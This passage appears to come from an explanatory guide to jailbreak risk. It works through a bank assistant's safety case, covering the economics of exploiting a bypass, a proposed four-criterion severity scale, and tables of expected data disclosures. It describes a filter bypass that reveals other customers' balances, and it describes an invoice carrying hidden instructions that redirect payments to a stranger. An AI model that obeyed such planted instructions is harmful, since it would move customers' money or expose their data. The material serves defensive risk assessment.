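This is a more realistic goal, but an attacker's profit also depends on how many times the exploit can be used before it is fixed. Suppose a bypass of the bank's assistant costs $5,000 to find and earns $100 per use. An attacker who uses it once loses money, while one who uses it 200 times makes $15,000 and could also profit by selling it to others. If the bank repairs the filter after 20 uses, the attacker has earned only $2,000 and loses $3,000 overall. Fast repairs can therefore deter attackers even if the first bypass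 is no harder to find.

Attacks can also suddenly become easier. Vassilev notes that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who wants dangerous instructions can try another model when one refuses. Switching models matters less to the bank, because only the bank's own systems hold its customers' balances.

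### Rating a bypass

An operator with limited staff also has to decide which bypasses to repair first. Anthropic proposed a severity scale with four criteria when it announced on 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 would return. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies the criteria to the supposed daughter's message and to an invented bypass that takes an expert two days.

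| Criterion | A high score means | Daughter's message | Two-day bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the attacker far beyond existing tools | High: discloses data that she could not get otherwise | High, for the same reason |
| Breadth | It works for many harmful tasks | Low: only balances | High: all account data |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort to turn into an attack | High: one message | Low: skilled work and many retries |
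| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain it | High: anyone might think of it | Low, until someone publishes it |

The criteria are useful because they separate what a bypass does from how soon many people could use it. But the June proposal gives no method for combining the four scores, so the bank could not use it to decide which of these two to repair first. Anthropic promises an immediate response only to jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems.

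Capability gain also depends on what else is available. If a competitor releases a model that gives the same help freely, the score falls even though the output is just as harmful. This makes sense for a company deciding whether its own model adds to the danger, but a government that cares about the total danger may want a different measure. Anthropic calls the scale a work in progress and expects it to change as more partners comment.

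### The bank's decision

The bank can now write a small safety case. Before looking at the results, its managers decide to accept at most one expected disclosure of another customer's data per year. They assume that 200 customers a year will try to obtain such data. Testers estimate the chance that a customer will get past both the filter and the main model after trying for different amounts of time.

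| Time the attacker will spend | Attackers per year | Chance of success | Expected successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 2 days | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Total | 200 | | 11.5 |

The ten most persistent attackers account for more than half of the successes, so a test that gave each tester only ten minutes would have missed most of the risk. If each successful attacker can look up 20 accounts before the bank notices, the bank has to expect 230 disclosures a year, so it cannot release the assistant in this form.

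The bank could instead check each lookup against a list of the accounts that the customer may see. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because the check only has to find one number in a finite list. It will still make mistakes if the list is out of date, for example if it includes an account that the customer used to hold jointly. If the check wrongly allowed 1% of forbidden lookups, the bank could also limit each customer to looking up five different accounts.

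| Option | Expected disclosures per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the filter alone | 11.5 × 20 = 230 | Refuse |
| Add the account check | 230 × 1% = 2.3 | Refuse |
| Add the account check and the limit of five | 11.5 × 5 × 1% ≈ 0.6 | Release |
| Release without any lookups | 0 | Release, but much less useful |

The third option barely meets the target. If the check wrongly allowed 2% of forbidden lookups, the expected number would be 1.15. The bank should therefore audit its list of joint holders and powers of attorney before it pays to test another thousand variants of the daughter's message.

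The bank also has to plan for someone posting a working bypass online. All 200 attackers might then succeed within minutes, and the rate would rise to 200 × 5 × 1%, or 10 disclosures a year. If the bank took a month to respond, it could expect about 1.4 disclosures in that year, which is over the limit. If it responded within a week, it could expect about 0.8. A public bypass would probably attract more than 200 people, so the bank should be able to turn off lookups within hours.

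For payment requests, however, the bank has only ten clean tests, all of them paraphrases. An uploaded invoice could also contain hidden instructions that tell the assistant to send the customer's money to a stranger. The account check would not stop this attack, because the account is hers. The bank should not release payments until it has tested such attacks and added a step in which the customer confirms the recipient and the amount outside the chat.

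So the bank releases the assistant with limits. Customers can ask about fees and look up their own accounts, but they have to make payments elsewhere. The managers also record what would make them withdraw the lookups: a confirmed public bypass, an audit that finds errors in more than 1% of forbidden lookups, or signs that far more than 200 people a year are trying.
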